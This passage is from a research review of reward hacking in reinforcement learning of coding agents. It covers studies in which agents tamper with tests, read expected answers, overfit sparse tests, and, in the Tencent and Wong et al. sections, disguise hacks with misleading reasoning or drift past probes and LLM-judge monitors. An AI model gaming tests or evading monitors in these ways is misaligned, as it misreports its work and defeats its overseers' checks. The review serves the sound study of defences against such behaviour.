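| Gain from selection (percentage points) | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Training an agent on its scores | Smooth improvement | Instability, then collapse |

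With an AUC of 0.764, A ranked the wrong patch above the correct one in about 24% of pairs, compared with about 33% for B. A developer who tested only selection would have had no reason to prefer A.

A and B differed in several ways at once. A's training data had two YES records for every NO, from several agents and several collections of issues. B's had one YES for every four NOs, all from Claude Sonnet 4 on a single collection. In separate experiments, the ratio of YES to NO records had a large effect on calibration. On records from Qwen3-Coder-Max, changing it from two YES per NO to one YES per eight NOs raised the calibration error from 0.121 to 0.541. AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738, and selection from 71.0% to 70.6%.

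A likely reason the two-to-one mix of passing to failing examples gave the lowest calibration error for Qwen3-Coder-Max is that it is close to the model's pass rate of about two-thirds, whereas a verifier trained mostly on failures learns to give low scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same mix also gave the lowest error for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which passes only about half the time. But if the match with the pass rate contributes, calibration will drift as training changes how often the agent succeeds.

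On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts, a verifier trained on Claude's records had an AUC of 0.778, compared with 0.785 for one trained on records from Qwen models. This is a smaller gap than the previous section might suggest. Combining the two sets of records gave 0.804. None of these records came from an agent that had trained against the verifier.

### Whether calibration explains it

Shum and colleagues argue that both low AUC and poor calibration destabilize training. With a lower AUC, they argue, wrong patches outscore correct ones more often, and each such pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

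SWE-RM's argument about calibration has a gap. The paper claims that a perfectly calibrated score gives, on average, the same policy update as knowing which patches are correct. This holds only under the further assumption that patches with the same score do not differ systematically in both correctness and the direction in which they push the policy. For example, if an agent is right 67% of the time, a verifier that scores every patch 0.67 has zero calibration error, but the agent learns nothing from it because every reward equals the group average. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) also notes that a constant score can have zero calibration error, and does not use calibration error to decide which reward is better.

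Poor calibration can also be harmless. If a verifier scored every patch 0.1 too low, it would be poorly calibrated, but subtracting the group average would remove the error. Training depends on the order and spacing of scores among attempts at the same issue.

AUC is closer to what training requires, but Shum and colleagues calculated it over all issues together. A verifier that only recognized easy issues would score well even if it couldn't tell correct patches from incorrect ones for the same issue. This may help explain why SWE-RM's AUC on Qwen3-Coder-Max's records was only slightly higher than the SWE-Gym verifier's (0.768 versus 0.752), although selection with SWE-RM was 9 points better.

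Agnihotri and Kapoor measured these properties while training a small model on mathematics problems with each of two versions of a 27-billion-parameter judge. On the model's own answers, the judges had calibration errors of 0.074 and 0.141 but similar AUCs of 0.956 and 0.943, respectively. The small model solved 76.8% of test problems when trained with the better-calibrated judge and 75.5% when trained with the other. That difference could be due to chance, and neither run collapsed. The researchers work for the company that built the better-calibrated judge, so they had an interest in finding a clear advantage.

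Halving the calibration error made no clear difference when the two judges ranked answers about equally well. For verifier B, poor ranking within issues seems a more likely cause of the collapse than poor calibration, but Shum and colleagues did not vary ranking and calibration separately.

### Noise or exploitation

Verifier B's collapse may have happened because its scores were too noisy for the agent to learn from. The collapse looks like reward hacking, but the agent may not have learned to exploit anything.

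Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied what random mistakes do. They consider a yes/no verifier whose errors depend only on whether a solution is correct. Let J be the share of correct solutions it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts, and let p be the probability that the policy writes a wrong solution to a given task. Under a common training algorithm, p changes at the rate

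dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1. If J is above zero, wrong solutions become rarer, and noise only slows this down. If J is below zero, wrong solutions take over. Experiments with a small model writing Python functions showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0. On hard bugs, where the policy never writes a correct patch, p stays at 1 whatever the verifier.

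*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found a similarly gradual effect in training runs on unit-test rewards with added false accepts and false rejects. The best average test reward during training was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30%, 0.851 at 40%, and still 0.781 at 50%, where the verdict contains no information. These runs used one random seed, and the best reward doesn't show whether performance later declined.

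An AUC above 0.5 means that at some threshold a verifier accepts a larger share of correct patches than of wrong ones. Verifier B, at 0.669, was clearly better than guessing. Random errors at that level should only have slowed the agent's learning, which suggests that B's errors followed a pattern. B may have consistently ranked patches in the wrong order on many issues, as Y does in the invented example, in which case training would make the agent worse without it finding anything new. The other possibility is exploitation, where training moves the agent towards unusual records that B scores too highly.

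*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, similarly concludes that random verifier errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. In one arithmetic experiment it describes, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The trained model ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

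Their review also includes an exception, an 8-billion-parameter model that collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped at random, even though J was 0.4. Noise alone can evidently cause collapse in some models and training set-ups. Shum and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so nothing in their objective kept the agent near its starting policy.

Records of the scores B gave during training could help distinguish these explanations. If the agent was exploiting B, those scores should have risen while its patches got worse. Shum and colleagues report only the agent's pass rate for that run. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their mathematics judge's average reward with the model's true accuracy. The reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the accuracy throughout 100 training steps, with no sign of exploitation.

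### Adding the score to the test result

Shum and colleagues also trained agents on a combination of tests and SWE-RM. The reward was

- 1 + score, if the patch passed the tests
- −0.5 + score, if the agent did not finish
- 0 + score, if the agent finished but the patch failed

Because the score lies between 0 and 1, a failing patch can never get a higher reward than a passing one. A passing patch with a score of 0.05 gets 1.05, and a failing patch with a score of 0.95 gets 0.95. A false accept by the verifier can only narrow this gap, which limits the damage as long as the group contains patches that pass.

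When all 16 finished attempts fail, the tests give them the same reward and only SWE-RM's score separates them. If the tests are unfair and some patches are correct, that score could help the agent. If every patch is wrong, training favours the wrong patch that SWE-RM scores highest, which is the problem with hard bugs described in the first section. Shum and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out issues that were too hard or too easy for the agent.

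When all 16 attempts pass the tests, the score again decides between them. SWE-RM could then steer the agent away from overfitting patches that the tests missed, but there is little reason to expect it to recognize them, because its training data labelled such patches YES.

After about 100 training steps, the agent trained on tests alone passed on 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues, and the agent trained on both tests and the verifier passed on 54.8%. The agent trained on the verifier alone improved faster at first but did worse later. Shum and colleagues then tested the agents on four other benchmarks.

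| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated verifier alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Combining the two rewards gives a modest gain of 15 issues out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt at each. A score near 52% on 500 issues has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 3-point difference is weak evidence by itself. The combination also came first on all four other benchmarks, which adds some support, but those benchmarks tested the same trained agents, so a lucky training run would raise the scores on all of them.

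An agent trained on SWE-RM alone did about as well as one trained on tests, and it did not collapse. This is good evidence that training on a learned verifier can work, at least for 100 steps. It does not rule out a later decline like the one Gao and colleagues saw in their text experiments.

The poorly calibrated verifier in the last row is a third one, separate from A and B, which Shum and colleagues trained on 5,000 records with one YES for every two NOs. They say that it was comparable to the others at selection but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. They give no figures for this, and 5,000 records is close to the size at which their verifiers began to have trouble with selection. Its low scores show that a bad verifier is a bad reward, but they are weaker evidence than the comparison of A and B on whether a test of selection would have revealed the problem. The comparison also leaves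 out the agent's scores before training, so it cannot show whether this verifier made the agent worse or just failed to improve it.

### What SWE-bench Verified can measure

SWE-RM used tests to label its training data, to compute part of the combined reward, and to evaluate the final results. A verifier that had learned to predict test results, including the wrong ones, would score well in that evaluation.

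Those mistakes were common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues from the benchmark that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems with the tests or the issue description in 59.4% of them, about 82 issues, or 16% of the benchmark.

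In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch need not share. For example, one set of tests imported a new function by a name that was not in the issue, so any correct patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was not part of the issue. One issue described a single missing result from a mathematics function, but its tests also covered two other bugs that the developers had fixed at the same time.

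These flaws cause false rejects. They affect all the agents in a comparison, so they do not by themselves explain why one did better than another. But 82 issues is more than five times the 15-issue gap between the combined reward and tests alone. An agent that learned to guess what developers' tests require could gain those 15 issues without repairing more bugs.

The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some issues or the developers' fixes, which suggests the models had seen this material in training. OpenAI did not test the Qwen models, but if SWE-RM's underlying model had also seen some of the fixes, its success at selection could partly come from recognizing them.

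Shum and colleagues also compared training mixes and context lengths by their results on SWE-bench Verified, then reported SWE-RM's final results on the same benchmark. Under the strict rule that Wu and colleagues apply, the benchmark's tests no longer count as held-back evidence, because they influenced the choice of verifier design. The reported gain from selection is therefore probably somewhat too high, but it is large enough that reusing the benchmark is unlikely to account for all of it.

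Tests can also accept incorrect patches. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a program searched repeatedly for incorrect patches that would pass. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified and for at least 25% of those from R2E-Gym, a collection that also supplied training records for SWE-RM. Because the program was deliberately looking for such patches, these figures do not show how many of the trained agents' patches were wrong.

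Switching benchmarks does not remove the difficulty. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

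## Training under a penalty from a hack detector: a controlled comparison

The collapse under SWE-RM's verifier B did not show whether the agent had exploited the verifier or just failed to learn from it. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) kept a second judgement of each training patch, which could expose exploitation because it did not affect the reward. They used this judgement to compare several defences against reward hacking, each applied to the same starting model.

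Three of these defences were penalties, in which a hack detector examined each attempt and cancelled the reward if it found signs of cheating. A false accept is a hack the detector misses, and a false reject is a valid solution it flags.

### The testbed and the auditor

Lu and colleagues at Tencent built on CATCH, a testbed for reward hacking in coding agents that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026. CATCH puts coding problems inside Python repositories whose tests an agent can pass without solving the problem. Its repositories all share one layout, so a single fix would have secured them all. The Tencent team therefore arranged 256 problems in eight layouts. Depending on the layout, the agent could change files that the tests relied on, read the expected answers, or interfere with the comparison of results.

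The policy was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned it on 8,000 examples of honest work and 3,000 examples of hacking. In each of the 160 reinforcement learning steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks, and the algorithm compared each attempt with the others at the same task. The model made 40,960 attempts over the whole run.

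The fine-tuned model did not hack on held-out tasks, but its fine-tuning data included examples of hacking. The experiment therefore measures how a learned behaviour spreads under further training, which is easier to study than how an agent discovers one. Even a small share of such examples can matter. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples contained hacking, and two of six models still began hacking within 100 steps. In the Tencent experiment the share was 27%.

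A separate auditor checked whether each attempt really solved its problem. Lu and colleagues count an attempt as a hack if it passes the repository's current tests but the auditor finds it wrong, so every hack is an overfitting patch. This definition includes honest mistakes that the tests miss and excludes correct solutions that also tamper with something. None of the defences in the table below had access to the auditor's verdicts.

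### The defences compared

After training, each agent made eight attempts at each of 120 held-out tasks, whose tests were still vulnerable. True Pass@8 is the share of tasks for which the auditor found at least one attempt correct. Before reinforcement learning, the model's true Pass@8 was 24.2%.

| Defence during training | Average hack rate in training | Hack rate on held-out tasks | True Pass@8 on held-out tasks |
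|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| KL penalty | 30.50% | 79.4% | 22.5% |
| Penalty from a judge reading reasoning and code | 39.55% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a judge reading code alone | 0.25% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty from execution checks | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Masking flagged attempts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Removing flagged tasks | 44.62% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Repairing the tests | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

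Both judges were Qwen3-32B, a model eight times the size of the policy. The execution checks tested for changes to protected files, reads of data that a solution did not need, and interference with the test machinery. They also reran the program in a clean copy of the environment. The masking, removal and repair arms all used these checks.

Without a defence, the agent rarely hacked for the first 50 steps. Hacking then rose sharply, and in the last ten steps 66% of attempts were hacks. The KL penalty delayed the sharp rise from step 72 to step 83 but had little other effect.

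Removing flagged tasks made matters worse, because one flag among 16 attempts was enough to remove a task. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of valid attempts would have about a 17% chance of removing a task each time the agent solved it in 12 of 16 attempts. By step 55, the run had lost 251 of its 256 tasks, and the attempts that triggered the removals had still earned their reward. Masking is less drastic, since it leaves only the flagged attempt out of the weight update.

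### Why reading the reasoning failed

Suppose a hack passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, which the detector cancels with probability m. The hack's expected reward is then 1 − m. The agent can increase its expected reward by writing an honest solution, but also by lowering m. Suppose the detector is a judge that flags a hack 80% of the time when the agent describes it candidly and 10% of the time when the agent describes it as something else. Changing the description then raises the expected reward from 0.2 to 0.9, even if the code stays the same.

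The judge that read the reasoning seems to have caught fewer than 1% of hacks after step 67 of training. The share of passing attempts whose code matched the reasoning before it apparently fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. Open admissions of tampering seem to have been less than a quarter as common as in the undefended run, and late hacks seem to have come with explanations that presented them as routine engineering.

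When Lu and colleagues removed the comments and documentation from these hacks and showed the code to the same judge, it caught many of them again. The evidence was already in the code, but the judge had missed it because of text that the agent controlled. The reward rose while true solutions did not, and the judge's errors shifted in the direction that increased the reward. This is exploitation in the sense that verifier B's collapse could not establish.

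The code-only judge received the code without the reasoning, comments or documentation, so the agent could evade it only by changing the code. The agent did not learn to do this in 160 steps, though it might have in a longer run or against a judge that revealed more about its verdicts.

Lu and colleagues argue against penalties in general, on the grounds that a penalty either teaches the agent to disguise its hacks or harms its learning by rejecting valid solutions. Their table supports the claim about disguise for only one of the three detectors, a judge. The other two penalties ended with no hacks in 960 held-out attempts, on tasks whose tests could still be hacked. Those two agents solved 47 and 46 of the 120 tasks, compared with 26 for the undefended agent, 29 for the model before reinforcement learning, and 56 for the agent trained on repaired tests. Penalties with a suitable detector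 therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement that repair did, and the remaining case against them is that their agents solved nine or ten fewer tasks than the agent trained on repaired tests.

### What false rejects cost

The code-only judge flagged 5.6% of valid solutions as hacks. Lu and colleagues think this happened because legitimate helper code looked suspicious without the reasoning that explained it. The execution checks also caused some correct but slow programs to lose their reward, because the checks' clean rerun allowed a program only 8 seconds, while the full test suite allowed 30.

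The effect of a false rejection on training depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose that 12 of 16 attempts at an easy task are correct and the detector wrongly rejects one of them. The average reward is 11/16 and the standard deviation is 0.46. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each of the 11 accepted attempts +0.67 and the rejected one −1.48, the same as the four wrong attempts. On a hard task with only one correct attempt, a false rejection leaves all 16 attempts with a reward of zero, and the agent learns nothing from them.

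Lu and colleagues stress that the code-only judge penalized about 86 valid solutions for every hack it caught. This ratio sounds worse than it is because an effective penalty makes hacks rare. If hacking stopped completely and the judge kept rejecting 5.6% of valid solutions, the ratio would be infinite.

The judge appears to have caught very few hacks. Two of the repair runs produced 29,709 valid passing attempts between them, or about 15,000 each. If the code-only run produced a similar number, the judge wrongly rejected about 830 of them and caught about ten of the roughly 100 hacks in the whole run. This is a rough estimate. Hacking was rare early in the undefended run too, so a few early catches may have been enough to stop it from spreading.

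It is less clear that false rejects explain why the penalties fell short of repair. In the two repair runs, the execution checks raised 448 false alarms, about 1.5% of valid attempts, although the true share may be higher because the system discarded duplicates. That rate appears much lower than the code-only judge's 5.6%, yet the agent penalized by execution checks solved one task fewer than the agent penalized by the judge. Masking used the same execution checks without a penalty, and its agent solved only two more tasks than the agent they penalized. If punishing valid solutions were the main problem, a lower false-alarm rate and masking should probably both have helped more.

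Evidence from mathematics also suggests that rejecting correct answers does moderate harm to training. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a rule-based checker rejected correct answers written in unexpected forms. Training with that checker ended at 51.8% accuracy, compared with 54.5% when the researchers corrected the false rejections.

### Repairing the tests during training

The repair method does not change the reward for a flagged attempt, only the tests for later attempts. A hack therefore earns its full reward once or a few times, however the agent describes it. Only evidence from execution can trigger a repair. If the system had also used the agent's reasoning, candid hacks would have led to faster repairs than disguised ones, restoring some of the incentive to hide hacks.

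Once the checks flag an attempt, Qwen3-32B proposes a change to the test set-up. The system accepts the change only if it meets three conditions:

- The task description and the existing scored tests stay intact.
- The flagged attempt now fails.
- A reference solution, along with earlier attempts that raised no flags, still passes.

These conditions also protect against false alarms. If the flagged attempt is correct, a change that makes it fail should also make the reference solution fail, so the system rejects the change. It rejected all 448 false alarms this way. In the most successful run, 11 direct repairs, copied to other repositories with the same weakness, secured all 256 repositories.

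As Lu and colleagues state, the protection assumes that all valid solutions give the same results on the tests. Their problems mostly have one right output for each input, but Wu and colleagues point out that two correct patches for an ordinary issue can behave differently. A new test could then accept the reference, reject a valid patch, and still meet the conditions.

The general approach does seem to work on more realistic software tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports 324 wrong fixes among agents' attempts at tasks from SWE-smith, a collection used to train coding agents. For 290 of them, the auditors obtained a new test that the reference fix passed and the wrong fix failed. In a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, 23 still accepted a wrong patch, and the auditors obtained such a test for all 23.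 Language models made every judgement that a patch was wrong, with no human labels to check them against.

The timing of repairs mattered a great deal. When Lu and colleagues tried to repair the repositories before training, using only hacks that the initial model could find, they fixed 9 of 256, and the agent trained on the result hacked 84.7% of the time on held-out tasks. They also tried starting repairs after an agent had already learned to hack under the reasoning-reading judge. Its hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but it had stopped only where hacking no longer worked. On held-out tasks with unrepaired tests, it still hacked 85.7% of the time.

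### One seed and familiar exploits

Each arm in the comparison is a single training run, and all of them used the same random seed. Lu and colleagues give confidence intervals and significance tests, but these account only for the choice of held-out tasks, not for the chance that a second run of the same arm would have ended differently. That chance is serious in this kind of training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on mathematics problems in which researchers trained against a yes/no judge with ten seeds, and five runs collapsed.

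The large differences in the table are still probably real. Hacking rose sharply between steps 57 and 83 in all four arms that failed, and it never did in the other four, which would be unlikely if the detectors made no difference. But a penalty that fails in, say, one run out of three could easily have produced the clean result reported for the code-only judge.

The advantage of repair over penalties is harder to assess. Lu and colleagues ran six versions of repair during training, which differed in how repairs spread, what information the system had, and how quickly new tests took effect. Agents trained with five of these versions solved 53 to 56 of the 120 held-out tasks, compared with 46 to 48 for the two successful penalties and masking. Agents trained with the sixth, in which each repair took effect 50 steps late, solved 47. Either the delay hurt performance or the result of a single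 run can vary by about as much as the gap between repair and the penalties. On a further 64 tasks, agents trained with the code-only penalty and with the main version of repair had the same single-attempt accuracy, 54.1%. The success criteria that the team fixed in advance compared repair with no defence, not with penalties.

The execution checks also had an unusual advantage, because they covered weaknesses that the team had built into the repositories. Each of the eight layouts matches an item on the checks' list. The 64 further tasks contained two kinds of leak that were absent from the agent's training, and the checks caught all 731 hacks that used them. But one of the checks already looked for reads of unneeded files and settings, which covers both kinds. One of the leaks also barely tested the checks, since even the undefended agent never exploited it.

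The code-only judge is a better guide to what a general-purpose detector can do, because it was an ordinary language model with a prompt. But that prompt came from CATCH and was written with these kinds of hack in mind.

### When the only fault is sparse tests

Most of the hacks described so far involved tampering with the tests or reading their answers. Lu and colleagues also prepared 32 tasks where neither was possible. The agent could not edit the tests, which ran in a separate process and compared results strictly, and there were no stray answers to read. The only remaining weakness was that the tests covered just two or three sample cases, so a hack on these tasks is a classical overfitting patch.

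One task is to find the largest possible greatest common divisor of a XOR b and a AND b, where a is given and b can be any whole number from 1 to a − 1. XOR gives a 1 wherever the binary digits of two numbers differ, and AND gives a 1 wherever both digits are 1. The formula appears to come from a programming contest. In *NUMBER THEORY(GCD and BIT).please help*, XX86 (2020) asks about the same problem and quotes the official explanation for the difficult case, in which a is one less than a power of two.

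When a consists entirely of ones in binary, a AND b equals b and a XOR b equals a − b. The expression is then gcd(a − b, b), which equals gcd(a, b), so its largest value is the largest divisor of a other than a itself. The two sample cases, 3 and 7, are prime, so the answer to each is 1. The agent's patch returned 1 for every number of this form.

| a | a in binary | Correct answer | Overfitting patch |
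|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1111 | 5 | 1 |
| 31 | 11111 | 1 | 1 |
| 63 | 111111 | 21 | 1 |

For a = 15, taking b = 5 gives 15 XOR 5 = 10 and 15 AND 5 = 5, whose greatest common divisor is 5.

The execution checks did not help against patches like this. Over 60 training steps on the 32 tasks, hacks made up 22.3% of attempts without the checks and 22.2% with them. The checks look for tampering, and these patches involved none, so the checks' perfect score on held-out tasks is weak evidence of how they would handle ordinary overfitting. Lu and colleagues did not train an agent on these tasks with either judge as a penalty, so it is unknown whether a judge reading the code would have recognized the mistake.

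### Tests from disagreements between patches

Comparing the agent's patches with one another did work. For each task, the system generated five new inputs from the problem description and ran all the passing attempts on them. If the description allowed only one answer and two attempts gave different outputs, at least one had to be wrong. Qwen3-32B then wrote new test inputs around the disagreement, and the system ran a reference solution to get the expected outputs. This led to 88 additions to the tests during training, and the average hack rate fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

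Only five values of a between 2 and 1,023 expose the gcd mistake: 15, 63, 255, 511 and 1,023. Five inputs drawn at random from that range would include at least one of them about 2% of the time. A model given the problem statement can find one far more often by choosing inputs where a shortcut is likely to fail.

Researchers used disagreement between patches to assess them well before language-model agents. Martinez, Kechagia and colleagues (2022), in *Test-based Patch Clustering for Automatically-Generated Patches Assessment*, collected 1,910 plausible patches from 25 Java repair tools. They generated tests from each patched program, ran them on the other patches for the same bug, and grouped patches that failed the same tests in the same way. Having a developer read one patch from each group halved the number to review in the median case. The tests separated the patches for 68 of 139 bugs.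 For the other 71, the patches may have behaved identically, or the tests may have missed a difference.

Grouping patches does not show which group is correct. The Tencent system uses its reference solution to decide. It can find a disagreement without the reference, but it needs the reference to write the new test. A reference is often available in training, but not for a bug that nobody has fixed. *BACE* (2026) instead turns both conflicting outputs into candidate tests, at least one of which is wrong. It then updates its confidence in each program and each test according to which programs pass which tests.

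Any method that relies on disagreement between patches has trouble when the patches share an error. If all 16 attempts at a task pass, and each independently contains the same mistake with probability 0.9, there is a 19% chance that all 16 contain it and no disagreement appears. At a probability of 0.99, the chance is 85%. Training that rewards the mistake raises this probability, so disagreement testing is most useful early, before most attempts share the same wrong answer. The Tencent system can also flag a unanimous output that conflicts with the task description, but that relies on a model detecting the conflict.

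Methods without a reference solution can even discard the test they need. *EvolveCoder* (2026) builds tests for reinforcement learning from candidate programs that disagree, then removes any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, treating such tests as probably wrong. If more than 90% of the programs returned 1 for a = 15, this rule would remove the correct test.

### Whether better tests make a better agent

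The fall from 22.3% to 2.1% is partly due to how a hack is defined. A hack has to pass the current tests, so once a new test catches a wrong patch, that patch counts as an ordinary failure. The hack rate would drop even if the agent kept writing the patch just as often for a while.

Held-out accuracy provides little evidence that adding disagreement testing to the execution checks improved the agent itself. The agent solved 35.0% of the held-out tasks within eight attempts both with and without disagreement testing. Its single-attempt accuracy was 13.9% with disagreement testing and 13.7% without it. Lu and colleagues do not report held-out hack rates for these runs, so it is unclear whether the agent became less likely to write overfitting patches on other tasks.

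A more careful experiment on sparse tests had a similar result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python exercises. One arm used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about a hundred generated tests. Zhang fixed the main comparisons in advance, used five seeds per arm, and repeated the experiment on three model families. In the main family, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On held-out exercises, the model trained with the generated tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7.

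Over 400 training steps, the share of rewarded attempts that were false accepts stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models were already making rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. This is close to the ideal case for a yes/no assessor, in which training preserves the relative odds of correct and overfitting patches that both pass.

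Zhang also found that in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt was a false accept, so all the positive reward went to programs that failed the fuller tests. For the exercise with the largest persistent error, the 55 wrong programs were all different as text. But Zhang found that such errors had a characteristic wrong output, and disagreement testing finds nothing when programs give the same wrong output.

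Zhang checked all 2,821 of these false accepts in the main family and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the generated tests, such as inputs the exercise did not allow or a convention it never specified. A system that adds tests automatically during training can introduce the same faults, which cause new false rejects.

The Tencent agent's hack rate on sparse tests was also fairly steady, averaging 22.3% over the run and 24.2% in the last ten steps. Tampering, by contrast, rose from almost nothing to two thirds of all attempts, possibly because a tampering method works on many tasks, so each success makes the next more likely, while returning 1 for numbers like 15 helps with only one problem. Larger agents may find ways of overfitting that work across tasks. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and he makes no claim about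 larger models or longer training.

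## How monitor design changes what a coding agent learns

The Tencent team ran each defence only once, so its results cannot show how often a given penalty would fail. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each experiment with ten seeds and varied the detector's design. They call the detector a monitor, which here means an assessor that examines an agent's attempts during training and affects what the agent learns from them.

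### The coding environment

The policy was Qwen3-4B, as in the Tencent experiment, but it had not been fine-tuned on examples of hacking. In each of 400 training steps, it attempted 16 LeetCode programming problems 16 times each. An attempt earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests.

The test set-up had a deliberate weakness that let an attempt replace the function that ran the tests. An attempt was a hack if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones. A run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if correct answers fell below half their starting rate. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as hacking.

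Wong and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained their main probe on examples of deception unrelated to the coding problems. The other was a language-model judge, usually Qwen3 235B, with a prompt that described reward hacking in general but not this hack. In the standard set-up, a flag from either monitor subtracted 3 points from an attempt's score, the same number it earned for passing the tests.

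### How accurate a monitor has to be

Suppose a monitor flags a share m of hacks and a share f of all other attempts, and the agent solves a problem honestly with probability s. If a hack always passes, it earns 3.5 − 3m on average, while an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3f. Hacking pays better whenever

m − f < 1 − s

Wong and colleagues put s at about 35% when hacking began to spread, so a monitor's margin, m − f, had to exceed 0.65. The table gives accuracy before training. The last two rows show monitors simulated by flipping true labels at random.

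| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks flagged | Other attempts flagged | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 86% | 67% | 4% | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 85% | 67% | 4% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 87% | 84% | 11% | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 92% | 87% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |

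Most runs penalized by the deception probe or the Qwen3 235B judge still ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude that models can evade highly accurate monitors, but that description overstates the accuracy of the probe, which missed half the hacks before training began. By this arithmetic, hacking already earned clearly more reward than not hacking under the probe and very slightly more under the judge, so an agent had an incentive to hack even if it never learned to evade either monitor.

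The simulated monitors give better evidence that the kind of error matters. The monitor with 70% accuracy had about the same margin as the probe and a much smaller margin than the judge, yet it did at least as well as either. Its mistakes were random, so the agent could not learn to cause them.

### Why accuracy before training predicts little

A test set measures a judge's average accuracy over one fixed collection of hacks, so two judges that each miss a third of them get the same score, even if they would affect training differently. Suppose the first judge misses every kind of hack a third of the time. It catches two thirds of the agent's hacks, whatever kinds the agent writes. The second always catches two kinds and always misses another. Hacks of the missed kind keep their full reward, so training makes them more common, and the share of hacks the judge catches falls towards zero.

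GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate as judges before agents were trained against them, but GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training. Agents trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of held-out problems, while those trained under Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, little better than the untrained model. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

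Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43% on three of the runs it penalized. The accuracy of the other three judges, which the agent had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same attempts. The intervals around these figures are wide, but none includes zero.

Hacks that got past Qwen3 235B came with somewhat more explanatory text, even though the judge's prompt told it not to trust explanations. An explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with this judge. But the correlation between such explanations and the judge's accuracy was −0.03, so they account for very little of the decline in its accuracy. The Tencent team's judge received only the code, which is a more dependable protection than a warning.

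### Two ways past a probe

An agent can get past a probe by writing hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. The model's activations can also change during training so that the probe gives the same text a lower score than before, which they call representation evasion. They measure representation evasion by running each response through both the original and the trained model, and they call the difference between the probe's scores drift.

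In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion appeared before drift. Drift appeared only after hacking was common, and averaged −0.24 on the probe's scale of 0 to 1 (95% interval −0.37 to −0.12). It was largest at the layer the probe read.

Drift does not prove that the agent was learning to fool the probe, because repeatedly rewarding hacks might by itself change how a model represents them. But that cannot explain the drift that occurred without hacking. In one run, the researchers set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of attempts at first. The agent never took up hacking, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. However, the share of a fixed set of hacks that the probe caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. This loss did not appear in the training record, which made the run look like a complete success.

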